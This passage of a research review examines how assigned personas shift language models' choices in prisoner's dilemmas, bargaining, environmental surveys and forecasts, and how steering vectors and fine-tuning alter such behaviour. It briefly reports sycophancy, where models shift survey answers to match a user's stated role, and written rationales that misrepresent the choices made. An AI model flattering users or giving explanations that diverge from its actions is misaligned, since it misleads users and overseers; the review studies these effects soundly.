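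If this is right, Qwen3 responds strongly to its role and looks disobedient only because the experimenter meant something different by "cooperative". Swapping one persona line for the other shifts its choices by 73 points, more than the same swap shifts any of the other four models in the main comparison. The size of a persona's effect therefore indicates whether the model uses the line, while the direction also depends on how the model understands the line in that particular story.

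This reading must also explain the results under the selfish instruction. A selfish suspect who considered only the penalties would choose A, the dominant action, but Qwen3 chose B about four times out of five. For this reading to hold, Qwen3 would have to take "selfish" to mean something like refusing to help the authorities. The ambiguity also doesn't explain by itself why Claude and Gemini change direction between two scales, since the story is the same at both.

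Another possible explanation is that a model mistakes the penalties for gains. Option B then earns 10 instead of 6 against a player who chooses A, and 2 instead of 0 against one who chooses B, so B is dominant. Since both players get 6 if both choose A and only 2 if both choose B, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but now a cooperative player chooses A and a selfish one chooses B. Qwen3 and Grok leaned the same way.

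The Arabic and Chinese prompts could cause this mistake because they list penalties and then instruct the player to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues inherited this flaw from an earlier set of prompts and kept it on purpose. The flaw can't explain the whole reversal. If Qwen3 had reversed completely in those two languages and ignored the line in the other three, the difference over all five would be 40 points, well short of 73. The model would have to misread the penalties in some of the other languages too. Han and colleagues have released the games, so readers should be able to check whether the reversal is strongest in Arabic and Chinese.

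If Qwen3 is choosing moves that help the interrogator because of its identity, a clearer story would reverse those choices. If instead it misreads the penalties, it may be weighing its role against payoffs it has ranked in reverse, and the remedy is to state gains instead of penalties or to ask the model about the rules before it plays.

Across scales, Qwen3 behaves much more like a model that follows its role than one that weighs a fixed value for the role against the payoffs. From the smallest scale to the largest, the saving from defecting grows 100,000-fold, while the difference between the two lines shrinks unevenly from 90 points to 57. Qwen3 also cooperated in every round or in none in 60% of its games, compared with 9% for Claude, and its partner's previous move made little difference to its choices. Guo's fair player, by contrast, stopped cooperating almost as soon as its partner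 defected.

Every player in this experiment had either the cooperative or the selfish line, so the results can't show whether Claude's 20-point difference at the larger scales came from the cooperative line raising cooperation, the selfish line lowering it, or both.

### Twenty characters in Split or Steal

A short biography leaves a model less to infer about how to act than a single adjective such as "cooperative". For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty biographies, each with a name, an age and a background. Beatriz, 21, believes the best of people and forgives easily. Pedro, 28, sells cars and is always thinking of his own gain. Hugo, 27, had a harsh upbringing and retaliates if someone betrays him.

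The game is a prisoner's dilemma with conversation. In each of 15 rounds, the two players exchange a message in European Portuguese and then choose simultaneously whether to split or steal. Each gets 3 if both split and 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Four fairly small open models (Ministral 3 3B, Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E4B) played the characters. Their partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, which was told how to talk but not how to choose. Each model played each character once at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 160 sessions.

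Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whatever role they were assigned. On the usual test, they appear to always make the same choice, and there was little opportunity to see any effect of Pedro's greed. The two Gemma models' choices varied more.

Leon and colleagues used another language model to help sort the characters into groups by personality. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most reliably, while self-interested and "analytical" ones stole most often from a partner who split. The analytical group contains only two characters, a detached rationalist and a young man who loves risk, so its result rests on 16 sessions. The labels are also loose, since the dutiful group includes Marta, who trains to win and always wants to be ahead.

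Other features of the design encouraged cooperation or made its cause harder to identify. Ministral often announced its choice at the end of its message, so the partner could respond to it before choosing. The partner followed no fixed rule, so a character may have split because it was kind or because its partner was friendly. Phelps and Russell's programmed partners avoid that problem but make the conversation less natural. Since the payoffs were the same throughout, the experiment can show that some characters steal more than others, but not what change in payoffs would lead Beatriz to steal.

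### Personas that earn more

A kind character gives up points in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in bargaining some roles help a model pursue its payoffs. Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, had six models haggle over one item in a made-up currency. The item cost the seller 40 to produce, the buyer would pay at most 60, and neither knew the other's limit. They had ten turns to agree. A price above 50 counted as a win for the seller, and one below 50 as a win for the buyer.

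Each player had one of seven personas. Six combined a disposition with tactics, and the seventh was a control with no personality. The competitive buyer, for instance, was a "cutthroat negotiator" who should push aggressively and spend as little as possible. The desperate player was supposed to exaggerate its need and beg. The results below come from 1,737 negotiations.

| Persona | Seller wins | Average price as seller | Buyer wins | Average price as buyer |
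|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 56.0 | 63% | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.1 | 62% | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.6 | 55% | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.5 | 61% | 46.7 |
| Control | 33% | 47.5 | 48% | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.9 | 42% | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.6 | 44% | 52.3 |

Any price between 40 and 60 gives the two players a combined gain of 20, so within that range a persona changes only how they split it. At the average prices, a seller without a personality kept about 7.5 of the 20, while a competitive seller kept 16. Models in the control condition had the same goal of selling high or buying low, but they pursued it less effectively than models with an aggressive character.

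If a model without a persona already maximised its earnings, adding a persona could only leave them the same or lower them, but here the aggressive personas raised them. In any experiment that compares a persona with no persona, the baseline shows how the model plays by default, which may be mild or unskilled. As a seller, Gemini 1.5 Flash got an average price of 40.07, barely above its cost. Some of its sales were above 50, so it must have made many others at a loss.

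However, character alone doesn't explain the improvement. "Push aggressively" is advice as well as description, and the line about spending as little as possible repeats the goal. A fairer test of character would give the control the same advice in neutral words. The desperate persona's results hint at how much tactics matter, since it won 61% of the time as a buyer and 44% as a seller with the same character.

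### The story as an unstated role

A model can also get a role from the story around a game. In Lorè and Heydari's experiment, the story of a chat between friends affected choices more than any other story. For GPT-3.5 and LLaMa-2 it also had more influence than any of the games, which made it the most influential feature of the prompt. For GPT-4 it was the second most influential. The prompt did not include the line "You are cooperative", but the word "friend" was apparently enough to suggest how such a person behaves.

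Story frames can change people's choices too. Lorè and Heydari point to an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in which people decided differently when the game was presented as a Wall Street venture rather than a community endeavour. A similar shift in a model therefore isn't necessarily a defect peculiar to machines, though the experiment doesn't show that people and models shift for the same reason. A person who hears "Wall Street" may expect less cooperation from the other player and, if their own willingness to cooperate depends on the other player's, may defect without identifying as a trader.

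GPT-4's explanations suggest that a story might affect a model's choices by changing what the points are for. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between friends, it wrote that the ultimate goal was to benefit the friendship, whose value would matter beyond the interaction. In the business version of another game, it wrote about firms that wanted to maximise profit. A friend who cooperates for the sake of the friendship may still be calculating well, but counting a benefit that the payoff table leaves out, much as Manoranjan and Gaikwad's industrialist may be taking scandals into account.

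Describing the players as friends can also lead a model to consider a future that the prompt doesn't mention. Lorè and Heydari report that GPT-4 stressed the longer-term relationship even though the prompt described a single encounter. An experimenter could separate this concern from a sense of how friends behave by stating that the friends will never learn each other's choices. If the model still cooperates, concern about the friendship's future becomes a less likely explanation and a sense of how friends behave a more likely one.

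The environmental story is the closest to the pollution games, and its effect varied by model. LLaMa-2 cooperated more in it than in any other story except the one about friends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated more in it than in the business, diplomatic and workplace stories. GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate less, treating it much like the business meeting. An industry leader at an environmental conference is both a businessperson and a party to a green commitment, and the models seem to have weighed those roles differently.

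The classic prisoner's dilemma story itself assigns a role. Han and colleagues' prompt makes the player a suspect, so its one-line trait is never the only description of the player. The game's fame may also matter. GPT-4 called a Stag Hunt a classic prisoner's dilemma, which suggests that it sometimes matches a problem to a familiar type before comparing the payoffs. A model may then draw on what textbooks say about such players, as it may with the baseline "You are a player in a strategic game". Removing the trait line removes neither the suspect role nor any such textbook associations.

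### What two players can show and four cannot

With two players, an experimenter can test nearly every combination of roles. Two trait lines make four ordered pairings, and Han and colleagues ran all of them at every scale. Seven personas make 49 pairings of seller and buyer, but four players with the same seven personas would make 2,401 combinations, even with the payoffs fixed. The experimenter can also replace the partner with a program, as Phelps and Russell did, and then any change in the model's choices must come from the model. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's game, each player's choice may depend on what it expects from three others, but the experimenter sees only the moves.

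Repeated games can reveal differences between players that a single choice can't. Guo's fair and selfish players behaved alike after a few rounds together, and only their reactions to a cooperating partner distinguished them. In a single round, a model that cooperates unconditionally would look the same as one that stops cooperating after the first betrayal.

On the other hand, the prisoner's dilemmas in these experiments are symmetric, with the same actions and payoffs for both players, so only the trait line distinguishes them. An industrialist and an activist have different things to lose, and the four-player game gives each its own payoffs. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a model keeps to a role when the role and its interests conflict, for an occupation that someone might want to simulate. The instruction "You are cooperative" nearly names the action that the experimenter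 will count, whereas "You run a major manufacturing conglomerate" leaves the model to work out what such a person would do about pollution.

In four-player games, a moderate change in individual choices can produce a much larger change in the group outcome. If each player independently chooses the green action 90% of the time, two players both choose it in 81% of games, and four players all choose it in 66%. If a persona lowers each player's rate to 70%, these figures fall to 49% and 24%. The group outcome is therefore a poor guide to how many players changed. The share of games that end in a Nash equilibrium can fall near zero when one devoted activist plays with three maximisers, or when all four models follow their roles.

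## Occupational personas in questionnaires and forecasting tasks

A model answering a questionnaire has no opponents, so it has no best response to work out and no equilibrium to reach. If its answer changes with the persona, the experimenter can rule out different expectations about other players' moves as the cause. The drawback is that nothing is at stake, so a model can agree that everyone should consume less without giving up any points.

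### Models and people on the same environmental survey

Germany's environment ministry and environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) have surveyed the public's environmental attitudes every two years since 1996. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) puts 17 of the survey's statements to 31 models from the US, Europe and China, and compares their answers with those of 2,552 people surveyed in 2024. Seven statements measure affect, meaning feelings such as worry about the conditions left to future generations. The other ten measure cognition, which here means judgements, such as whether economic growth has natural limits, rather than factual knowledge. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating greener attitudes.

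Nineteen models scored above the German average on both measures and four scored below it on both. The green lean is moderate, since 22 of the 31 models fell within one standard deviation of the human average. It also varies between models. Both Grok models were among the six lowest, while three Claude models and GPT-4.1 scored high on cognition but rather low on affect, perhaps because an assistant hesitates to agree that something makes it angry. Kunkel and colleagues found no systematic link between the scores and a model's size, release date or country of origin. In *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, Bush, Aksoy and colleagues gave five models sustainability questionnaires 100 times each and also found significant differences between them. Experimenters therefore have to measure the lean in each model rather than assume a standard one.

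The human average comes from a sample in which people with high incomes and a high level of education were over-represented, and weighting didn't fully correct this (Umweltbundesamt, *Zeitreihenband zur Umweltbewusstseinsstudie 2024 (Factsheet)*, 2026). The scientific report on the survey, *Umweltbewusstseinsstudie 2024* (Frick, Fülling and colleagues, 2026), found more worry and anger about climate change among very highly educated people. The sample may therefore be greener than the population, and if so, the models' lead over the whole population is larger than it looks. The report also found that environmental awareness had declined, so models trained on older text may partly reflect an earlier and greener public.

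### Answering as a CFO, an activist or an economic liberal

Kunkel and colleagues then gave roles to Grok 4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The six occupational roles were the CFO of a large corporation, a technology start-up founder, an employee of an NGO for social and environmental justice, an economically liberal politician, a sustainability manager and a scientist.

The NGO role raised affect and cognition scores in all three models. With the economic liberal role, the models tended to score lower on both than they did without a role. With the CFO and start-up founder roles, they stayed closer to their usual answers, though often somewhat below them. These shifts went in the directions the role descriptions suggest, unlike the reversals Han and colleagues found with "You are cooperative". Without a comparison group of real CFOs, the small shift under the CFO role could mean either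 that the models play the role mildly or that real CFOs differ little from the average.

To measure the size of a shift, Kunkel and colleagues treat a model's two scores as a point on a plane. If the model scores a₀ on affect and c₀ on cognition at baseline, and a and c in a role, the role has moved it by

d = √((a − a₀)² + (c − c₀)²)

Suppose a model scores 7 on both affect and cognition at baseline. As an NGO employee it scores 9 on affect and 8.5 on cognition, a shift of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. As an economic liberal it scores 5 and 5.5, which is also a shift of 2.5. The average shift is 2.5, even though the two roles moved the model in opposite directions and its average scores across them equal the baseline.

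The next table gives the averages over the six occupational roles for prompts that begin "You are" and prompts that begin "I am". The last column gives the distance between the midpoints of a model's "You are" and "I am" answers.

| Model | Average shift, "You are" | Average shift, "I am" | Distance between midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 |
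| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

All the models' default scores lie roughly between 6 and 10, so an average shift of 2 is large. Kunkel and colleagues plot the individual roles but give numbers only for these averages. They describe two baselines, a prompt without a role and one with the neutral role of a "helpful assistant", but the averages don't separate the two. If "helpful assistant" also changes the answers, the size of a CFO's shift depends on which baseline is used. Their open data, the *Benchmark Dataset for Environmental Values and Sustainability Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), covers several prompting conditions and may allow readers to check this.

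### "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO"

The prompt "You are the CFO of a large corporation" assigns the model a role, while "I am the CFO of a large corporation" describes the user without changing the model's role. Kunkel and colleagues treat a shift in the model's answers after the second prompt as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to adapt answers to the user's apparent beliefs. A user may cause such a shift unintentionally, for instance through personal details saved in a product's settings.

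Of the three models, Grok changed its answers most when the prompt gave the model a role, and Claude changed its answers most when the prompt stated the user's role. Only Claude changed its answers more for the user's role than for its own. GPT-5.2 changed its answers least under both wordings.

But a model whose answers shift after "I am a CFO" may be predicting a CFO's answers rather than flattering the user. Many of the survey's statements are in the first person, such as the one about future generations, which begins "It worries me", and the model may take "me" to be the CFO. Kunkel and colleagues rely on this reading in another test. They gave the models first-person descriptions of five attitude types from the German survey, ranging from committed environmentalists to people who find the fear of climate change exaggerated. The kind of shift that counts as a fault in the CFO test counted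 as accuracy here if it brought a model's scores close to those of the real group.

Some statements avoid this ambiguity, such as the claim that climate change also threatens the foundations of life in Germany. If a model agrees with that claim less often when the user is a CFO, sycophancy is the more likely explanation.

The models also played the attitude types imprecisely. Grok's answers differed from those of the real groups by 1.95 points on average, Claude's by 2.25 and GPT-5.2's by 2.29, even though the descriptions nearly specified the answers. When the models played the two types opposed to environmental policy, their affect scores fell, but their cognition scores didn't always fall.

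Opposite shifts cancel out in a midpoint, as they do in the worked example, so the last column of the table doesn't support Kunkel and colleagues' conclusion that the choice between "You are" and "I am" affects GPT-5.2 least. GPT-5.2's average shift drops from 1.28 to 0.74, so its answers under the two wordings must differ by at least 0.54 for the average role. The minimum for Grok is almost the same, at 0.55.

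### Households and chief executives as forecasters

A persona might also change how a model uses evidence. *Bridging Expectation Signals* (Wang and Liu, 2026) tested this with two personas, a 35-year-old managing a household's finances and the CEO of a firm. The 35-year-old forecast the household's income growth for the next year, and the CEO forecast the firm's real profit growth. Both started from an expectation of 3% and then received two growth figures, one for their own income or firm and one for the national economy, each either +5% or −5%. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each made 30 forecasts for every combination of persona and news, 720 in total.

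Wang and Liu start from the Kalman filter, a standard method for revising an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. It gives more weight to more reliable measurements. They then estimate the weights that each model appears to use:

forecast = w₀ × 3 + w₁P + w₂N + w₃PN

Here P is the personal or company news, N is the national news, and w₃ captures any interaction between them. The paper's rational benchmark requires w₀, w₁ and w₂ to add to 1 and w₃ to be zero. For GPT-4o as a household, the weights are 0.48, 0.65, 0.54 and −0.02. When both pieces of news are good, the formula gives 0.48 × 3 + 0.65 × 5 + 0.54 × 5 − 0.02 × 25, or about 6.9%, compared with the model's actual average of 7.02%.

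| Model | Household: own news | Household: national news | CEO: own news | CEO: national news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Both personas gave more weight to their own news than to national news, though the difference was negligible for DeepSeek's household. Wang and Liu emphasise that the CEO paid more attention to the national economy than the household did. But the CEO also reacted more to its own news, and in DeepSeek this increase was larger than the increase for national news. The Gemini figures are unreliable. Gemini's average forecasts as CEO imply weights of about 0.70 and 0.61, which would make the CEO less responsive than the household. The same four averages also appear in the results for a different model.

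The larger problem is that the two personas forecast different quantities. Company profits usually swing more than household incomes, so a CEO may be right to react more strongly to the same news. Asking both personas to forecast the same quantity, such as national unemployment, would show whether the role itself changes how a model weighs evidence. The study also had no condition without a persona.

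Some of the biases that Wang and Liu report may also come from the study's design. GPT-4o, in the household role, raised its forecast by about 4 points after two pieces of good news and cut it by about 8 after two pieces of bad news. They compare this difference to human loss aversion. But the starting point was 3%, so news of −5% was 8 points away and news of +5% only 2, and even a forecaster with no aversion to losses would react more to the bad news. They take the mostly negative w₃ to mean that each piece of news loses influence when the other is present, but no prompt contained only one. Since the starting expectation never varied, a low w₀ could reflect general pessimism as easily as neglect of the starting point.

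Wang and Liu also trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples of a rational rule with a weight of 0.4 on own news and 0.2 on national news. After training, the household persona used weights of 0.42 and 0.22, and the CEO persona used 0.49 and 0.30. Training brought both personas close to the rule but left a small difference between them.

### Economist personas that made no difference

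Roles had almost no effect on accuracy in a larger forecasting experiment. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,368 economics-related personas and had it forecast inflation, growth and unemployment for 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For comparison, they generated 100 forecasts per round using the same prompt without a persona. The average errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31).

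The thousands of persona biographies produced nearly the same forecasts. Equal errors alone would not show this, because some personas could have been too high and others too low. For current-year inflation, the typical standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points among the personas and 0.16 among the human experts.

The choice of personas helps explain this. Iadisernia and Camassa kept only descriptions of people with expertise in European monetary policy and removed any that expressed an opinion. Each persona received the same central bank statement and economic data, and forecast the same quantities. A description of an economist who studies business cycles implies little about what inflation forecast to make, whereas "economically liberal politician" implies a good deal about how to answer a statement on growth and the environment. The result may not hold for every forecasting prompt.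 Iadisernia and Camassa note that Hansen and colleagues (2025) found a measurable loss of accuracy when they removed detailed personas from a similar simulation of the US survey.

Personas should have little effect on a model's choices in a game if the model uses the payoff table as it uses economic data, to find one correct answer. Large persona effects in a game whose prompt includes the payoff table would suggest that the model is treating the choice as a question of values.

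### Stated attitudes and costly choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in concrete situations. People are often inconsistent in this way. In the German survey, Frick and colleagues found that 66% were strongly or very strongly worried about climate change, but according to Umweltbundesamt's *Indicator* (2025), only 15% said they were actively involved in protecting the environment.

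*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models reported in a questionnaire with those they acted on in everyday dilemmas. The two agreed only weakly, as they did for people, so a model's score on an attitude survey may be a poor guide to how it acts. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that written reasoning didn't close the gap between reported values and behavior. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved consistency more than intervening in the reasoning did.

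The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers are allowed. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from direct comparisons between values and once from choices in dilemmas. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When Llama 3.1 405B always had to pick a side, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" in the direct comparisons, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Kunkel and colleagues required a single number without explanation, so some of the attitudes they recorded may be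 weak ones that the model would have qualified if allowed.

Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This often made the model's choices agree less with the ranking, including in every Claude model they tested. A persona with clearly stated values may therefore still not lead a model to make choices that match them.

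Even in these dilemmas, the model loses nothing by its choice, and a questionnaire is still weaker evidence of what a model would give up. In the factory example, one model might value clean production at 2 extra points and another at 14. Both would agree on a questionnaire that the environment matters, but only the second would turn down a 12-point gain from polluting.

Kunkel and colleagues' questions about money come closer to measuring this value. Most models put the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide between 50 and 200 euros, below the German agency's estimate of 300 euros for the damage it causes. These valuations were only weakly related to the models' other environmental scores, so a model can give greener answers than the public and still put a modest price on pollution. The evidence is shaky because the amount one model would invest in ecosystems could change by orders of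 magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions.

The models' advice was more consistent with their attitudes. Models with higher cognition scores tended to recommend habits that would save more carbon, up to about 5 tonnes per person a year. However, only the user would have to act on this advice, by giving up flights and meat.

### A default green lean in payoff games

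A model that favors the environment by default might choose clean production in a game whatever its persona, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute the choice to the persona. This is most likely with a business role. Suppose a model's default preference is worth 4 points and the industrialist persona removes 3 of them. The model will still choose clean production whenever polluting earns less than 1 point more. An observer might conclude that the industrialist fears scandals, when the persona made the model less pro-environment. Kunkel and colleagues' CFO persona stayed close to the default, which suggests that a business role may leave much of the preference in place.

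Comparing the model with and without its persona removes this problem only if the lean is equally strong in both conditions, and it may not be. Manoranjan and Gaikwad's baseline prompt tells a numbered player to choose from the payoff information, which could suppress a lean that returns once the instruction is gone. If a model chose the green action only when it had a persona, it might then do so with any persona, even an irrelevant one.

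In the questionnaires, the NGO employee and the economic liberal moved in opposite directions from the same default, so the roles had an effect that the lean can't explain. A green attitude also doesn't guarantee cooperation. GPT-3.5 tended to cooperate less when Lorè and Heydari set their games at a conference on environmental regulation. Survey scores can't be converted into game points, but a moderate lean would probably matter more when the payoffs are close than in the debt crisis, where polluting earns the industrialist far more than clean production does.

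Measuring a persona's lean in a game would require two more controls. The first is to use a persona with no stake in the environment, such as a piano teacher, in the same story and without the instruction to use the payoffs. If the piano teacher chooses the green action as often as the activist does, the activist's identity explains little. The second is to remove the environment from the story and call the actions A and B, while keeping the payoffs. If a model without a persona then stops choosing the action that had been green, it was responding to the environmental wording, and the experimenter can subtract that response when estimating the persona's effect.

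## Persona effects inside the network and after fine-tuning

When a persona prompt changes a model's choices, we don't know what happened inside the model between the prompt and the choice. Researchers can investigate this by changing the model instead of the prompt. They can alter the network's internal signals while it runs, or fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it behaves differently in every later conversation.

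### Activations and steering

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The list marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a plane. The difference between two points gives a direction in that space.

To find a direction for a trait such as altruism, researchers record the activations for altruistic text and for selfish text, and subtract one average from the other. Steering adds a multiple of this difference to a layer's activations as the model writes:

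h′ = h + αv

Here h is the layer's activations, v is the steering direction and α is the steering strength. Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) for altruistic text and (1, 2) for selfish text. Then v is the difference between these averages, (2, −1), and steering a neutral state of (2, 2) with α at 0.5 gives (3, 1.5). A negative α steers the model towards selfishness. The prompt stays the same, so a systematic change in the model's choices must come from the added vector.

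### An altruism vector in six games

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as charitable giving and helping coworkers, and put five altruistic and five self-interested instructions in front of each. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the selfish answer scored below 50. Their altruism vector was the average difference in activations between the paired answers at layer 20 of 28.

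The model then played six games. In the dictator game, it divided $100 with a partner who had no say. In the ultimatum game, the partner could refuse the split, leaving both with nothing. In the trust game, any money the model sent was tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. The other three were a prisoner's dilemma, a game about overfishing a shared lake, and an apology game in which the model had cost its partner $100 and chose how much to repay.

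Without steering, the model gave away $15 on average in the dictator game, compared with $55 at a steering strength of 3. Steering the other way had a much weaker effect, and at strengths beyond −2 the model's offers in the dictator and ultimatum games went up again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction in this network. At extreme strengths, the text became less coherent and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

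They also found that altruistic instructions alone shifted the activations along the vector, while self-interested instructions left them roughly where they were with no instruction. Prompts and steering vectors may therefore act partly through the same internal signals, although a shift that accompanies a choice may not cause it.

Steering changed the model's written reasons along with its choices, but not always by the same amount or in the same direction. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer at a steering strength of −3 and almost never at 3. In the apology game, raising the strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating of the answers but increased the payment by only half. In the trust game with a partner who had previously returned nothing, stronger steering with a separate forgiveness vector made the answers sound more forgiving, yet the model sent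 less money, often about $30, and described this as a cautious way to rebuild trust. Anyone who read only the explanations would have misjudged the choices, which is one reason to treat written rationales as weak evidence.

Sun and Zhang also extracted vectors for what the model expects of others. These vectors changed its predictions about a partner's generosity more than the vector for its own altruism did, so its expectations of others and its own altruism seem to be partly separate in the network.

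### Tracing one word to a choice

The altruism vector averages over many instructions, so it can't show how a particular persona line works. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B that it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" before it played the dictator game. The model gave away an average of 49.1% of the money with the generous line, 22.1% with the selfish line and 46.4% with neither.

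They then analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of features, many of which have recognisable meanings. They selected the 2,048 features, out of millions, that differed most between the two lines and differed consistently across nine versions of the prompt.

To test whether these features affected the choice, they kept "generous" in the prompt but replaced some of the features' values with those recorded under "selfish", a technique called activation patching. Replacing a few hundred features that were also active in multi-step reasoning problems cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two lines. Replacing the same number of other candidate features, chosen at random, cut it by 0.6 points. Patching is better evidence about a persona prompt than steering with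 an arbitrary strength, because the model actually produced the substituted values under the other persona line.

The features that mattered most promoted words about dividing money, such as "split", "equal", "zero" and "minimal". Features tied to emotional words had little effect. So the persona word may work mainly by making certain divisions more likely.

Zhang and colleagues also turned the difference into a steering vector and applied it without any persona line. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money by default, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. The vector barely changed answers to arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just raising or lowering numbers in general. Negative steering worked in Llama, unlike in Qwen. This may be partly because Llama gave away nearly half its money by default in the dictator game, which left more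 room for its giving to fall, but that doesn't explain the trust game, where its default investment was already low.

### The default assistant is also a character

With no assigned trait, Qwen's activations resembled those it had under a selfish instruction, while Llama gave nearly as much as it did under a generous one. A model without a persona still has a default character, which varies between models.

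Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, located this default in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prepared five system prompts for each of 275 roles and had the models answer 240 questions under every prompt. They then averaged the activations for each role and compared the averages. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most had fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, at one end and roles such as evaluator, analyst and consultant at the other.

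On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the professional end. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the models' average activations when fully playing other roles.

Many occupations are near the Assistant end, and the team picked 50 roles from there for one test, including researcher, lawyer and economist. When the team gave Qwen the economist role and asked where it came from, it still said that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it said that it was born in São Paulo. Assigning the economist role may therefore add an occupation to the default Assistant persona without replacing it. This would fit Kunkel and colleagues' finding that models answering a survey as a CFO stayed close to their usual answers, though that study tested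 different models.

A zealot was among the roles least like the Assistant in Gemma and Llama, so a passionate activist persona might move a model further from its default than an industrialist persona does. This guess is untested, but it matters when comparing the two. If the industrialist persona has a small effect on choices, the model may simply have taken on little of the role.

Marks and colleagues argued that the default persona also draws on characters the network learned before it was trained as an assistant. The team took versions of Gemma and Llama without that training, steered them towards the Assistant end, and had them complete the phrase "My job is to". The steered models more often described supportive and professional roles such as therapist and consultant. A researcher who compares an activist persona with "no persona" is therefore comparing it with something like a helpful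 consultant.

The task may also affect how far a model moves from that default. In conversations without a system prompt, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues could predict much of a model's position on the axis from the user's latest message. Technical questions and well-defined tasks kept the model near the Assistant end. In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's policy game, the persona in the system message may therefore push the model away from the Assistant end while the scenario in the user's message pulls it back.

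However, these positions don't show what a model will choose. The directions that distinguish the roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations, and the models in the experiment didn't have to give up payoffs for a role.

### Training a model on a utility function

Steering stops when the program stops adding the vector. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it changes the network's weights, the numbers the network learned in training. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on two explicit objectives, one self-interested and one based on Immanuel Kant's ethics.

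The main game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97% of the time, compared with 30% for people, and changing the payoffs made little difference. A prompt describing it as purely self-interested reduced its cooperation rate to 66%. But when the other player had already cooperated, the model with this prompt still cooperated almost every time, although defecting would have earned it more at no risk.

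The self-interested objective is the expected number of points:

U_self = Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) π(ζ)

The sum runs over every possible sequence of moves ζ. The player's own strategy is x, its belief about the other player's strategy is ŷ, η is the probability of the sequence and π is the number of points the player receives. The Kantian objective adds a second sum:

U_Kant = (1 − κ) Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) π(ζ) + κ Σ η(x, x, ζ) π(ζ)

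The second sum replaces the player's belief about the other player with the player's own strategy x, so it gives the points the player would earn if both followed the same strategy. This reflects Kant's principle that people should act on rules they could want everyone to follow. The weight κ determines how much this sum counts, and Lu, Dhanda and colleagues set it to 0.5.

To apply this objective to the lake game, suppose North expects South to pollute. Fitting a filter would earn North 3, or 6 if South did the same, while polluting would earn it 4 in either case. To a Kantian North, the filter is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 and polluting is worth 4, so it fits the filter. If the filter cost 5 instead of 4, it would be worth only 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, and North would pollute. A Kantian player therefore weighs the cost of cooperating rather than following a cooperative role regardless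 of cost.

For each objective, the team computed the best strategy in 400 sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and trained GPT-4o on the worked solutions. Most of the examples had payoffs for which the best strategy under the objective differed from the one an altruistic or inequality-averse player would choose.

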